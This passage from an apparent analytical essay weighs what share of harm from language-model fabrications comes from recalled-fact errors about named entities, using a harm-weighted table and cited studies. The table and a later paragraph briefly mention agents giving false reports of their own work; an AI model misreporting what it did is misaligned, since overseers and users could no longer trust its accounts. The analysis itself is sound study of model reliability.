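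| Faulty reasoning or arithmetic | Neither | 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 | 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 |
| Misreported document | Neither | 30 × 0.5 × 4 = 60 | 30 × 0.2 × 1 = 6 |
| False report of an agent's work | Neither | 10 × 0.8 × 5 = 40 | 10 × 0.2 × 2 = 4 |
| **Total** | | **130** | **130** |

The broad share is 40% of fabrications by number. Weighted by harm, it is 15% if people trust delegated work and 85% if they trust recalled facts. Both sets of weights are somewhat extreme but not absurd. The first might suit a company that lets agents update its records, and the second might suit a student who uses a chatbot as an encyclopedia.

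The strict share changes much less, from 10% of the errors to 4% or 8% of the harm. To cause half the total harm, each of these errors would have to do nine times as much damage as the average of the other errors. That could happen in a service that mainly answers short questions about named drugs, but it seems unlikely for general-purpose assistants.

### Are entity questions central?

The best case for treating entity questions as central rests on the broad count. Invented court cases, references and software packages are among the most clearly documented fabrications in real use, and they usually involve the same lack of knowledge as a wrong birthday. People also still ask for a lot of information, especially outside work. A long explanation may contain a dozen recalled facts, and short questions let researchers test such facts one at a time.

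A model that could detect the limits of its knowledge would also avoid some errors that the strict count excludes. For example, a reliable check on unfamiliar case names might have stopped ChatGPT from writing out the supposed decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, even though that request was for a long text.

One objection is that this resemblance can be loose. The broad count groups birthdays, precedents and software packages because all three come from memory, but the known circuit responds to a name in the prompt. No experiment has shown that the same circuit controls whether a model produces a name that the prompt doesn't contain. Even for short questions that contain names, Kim and colleagues found that models could often answer correctly when the question was rephrased, so better recognition of unknown names would still leave many errors.

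Patterns of use also suggest that fewer harmful fabrications resemble entity questions. People increasingly give models documents to work from and tasks to complete, and search makes recall less important when they want a fact. The remaining errors depend more on whether the model reads its sources correctly and reports its actions honestly. Hagar and colleagues' results suggest that a model can get names and numbers right while misrepresenting who said what, which a better score on short factual questions would not reveal.

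The case against entity questions being the main source of harm is convincing for the strict count. They are a minority of what people ask, so they would cause most of the harm only if their error rates were unusually high or their errors unusually harmful. The case is much weaker for the broad count, where failures of recall could plausibly cause anything from a small part of the harm to most of it. Better counts of errors would narrow that range only partly, because the weights in the table depend on what people check and what they do with the answers.
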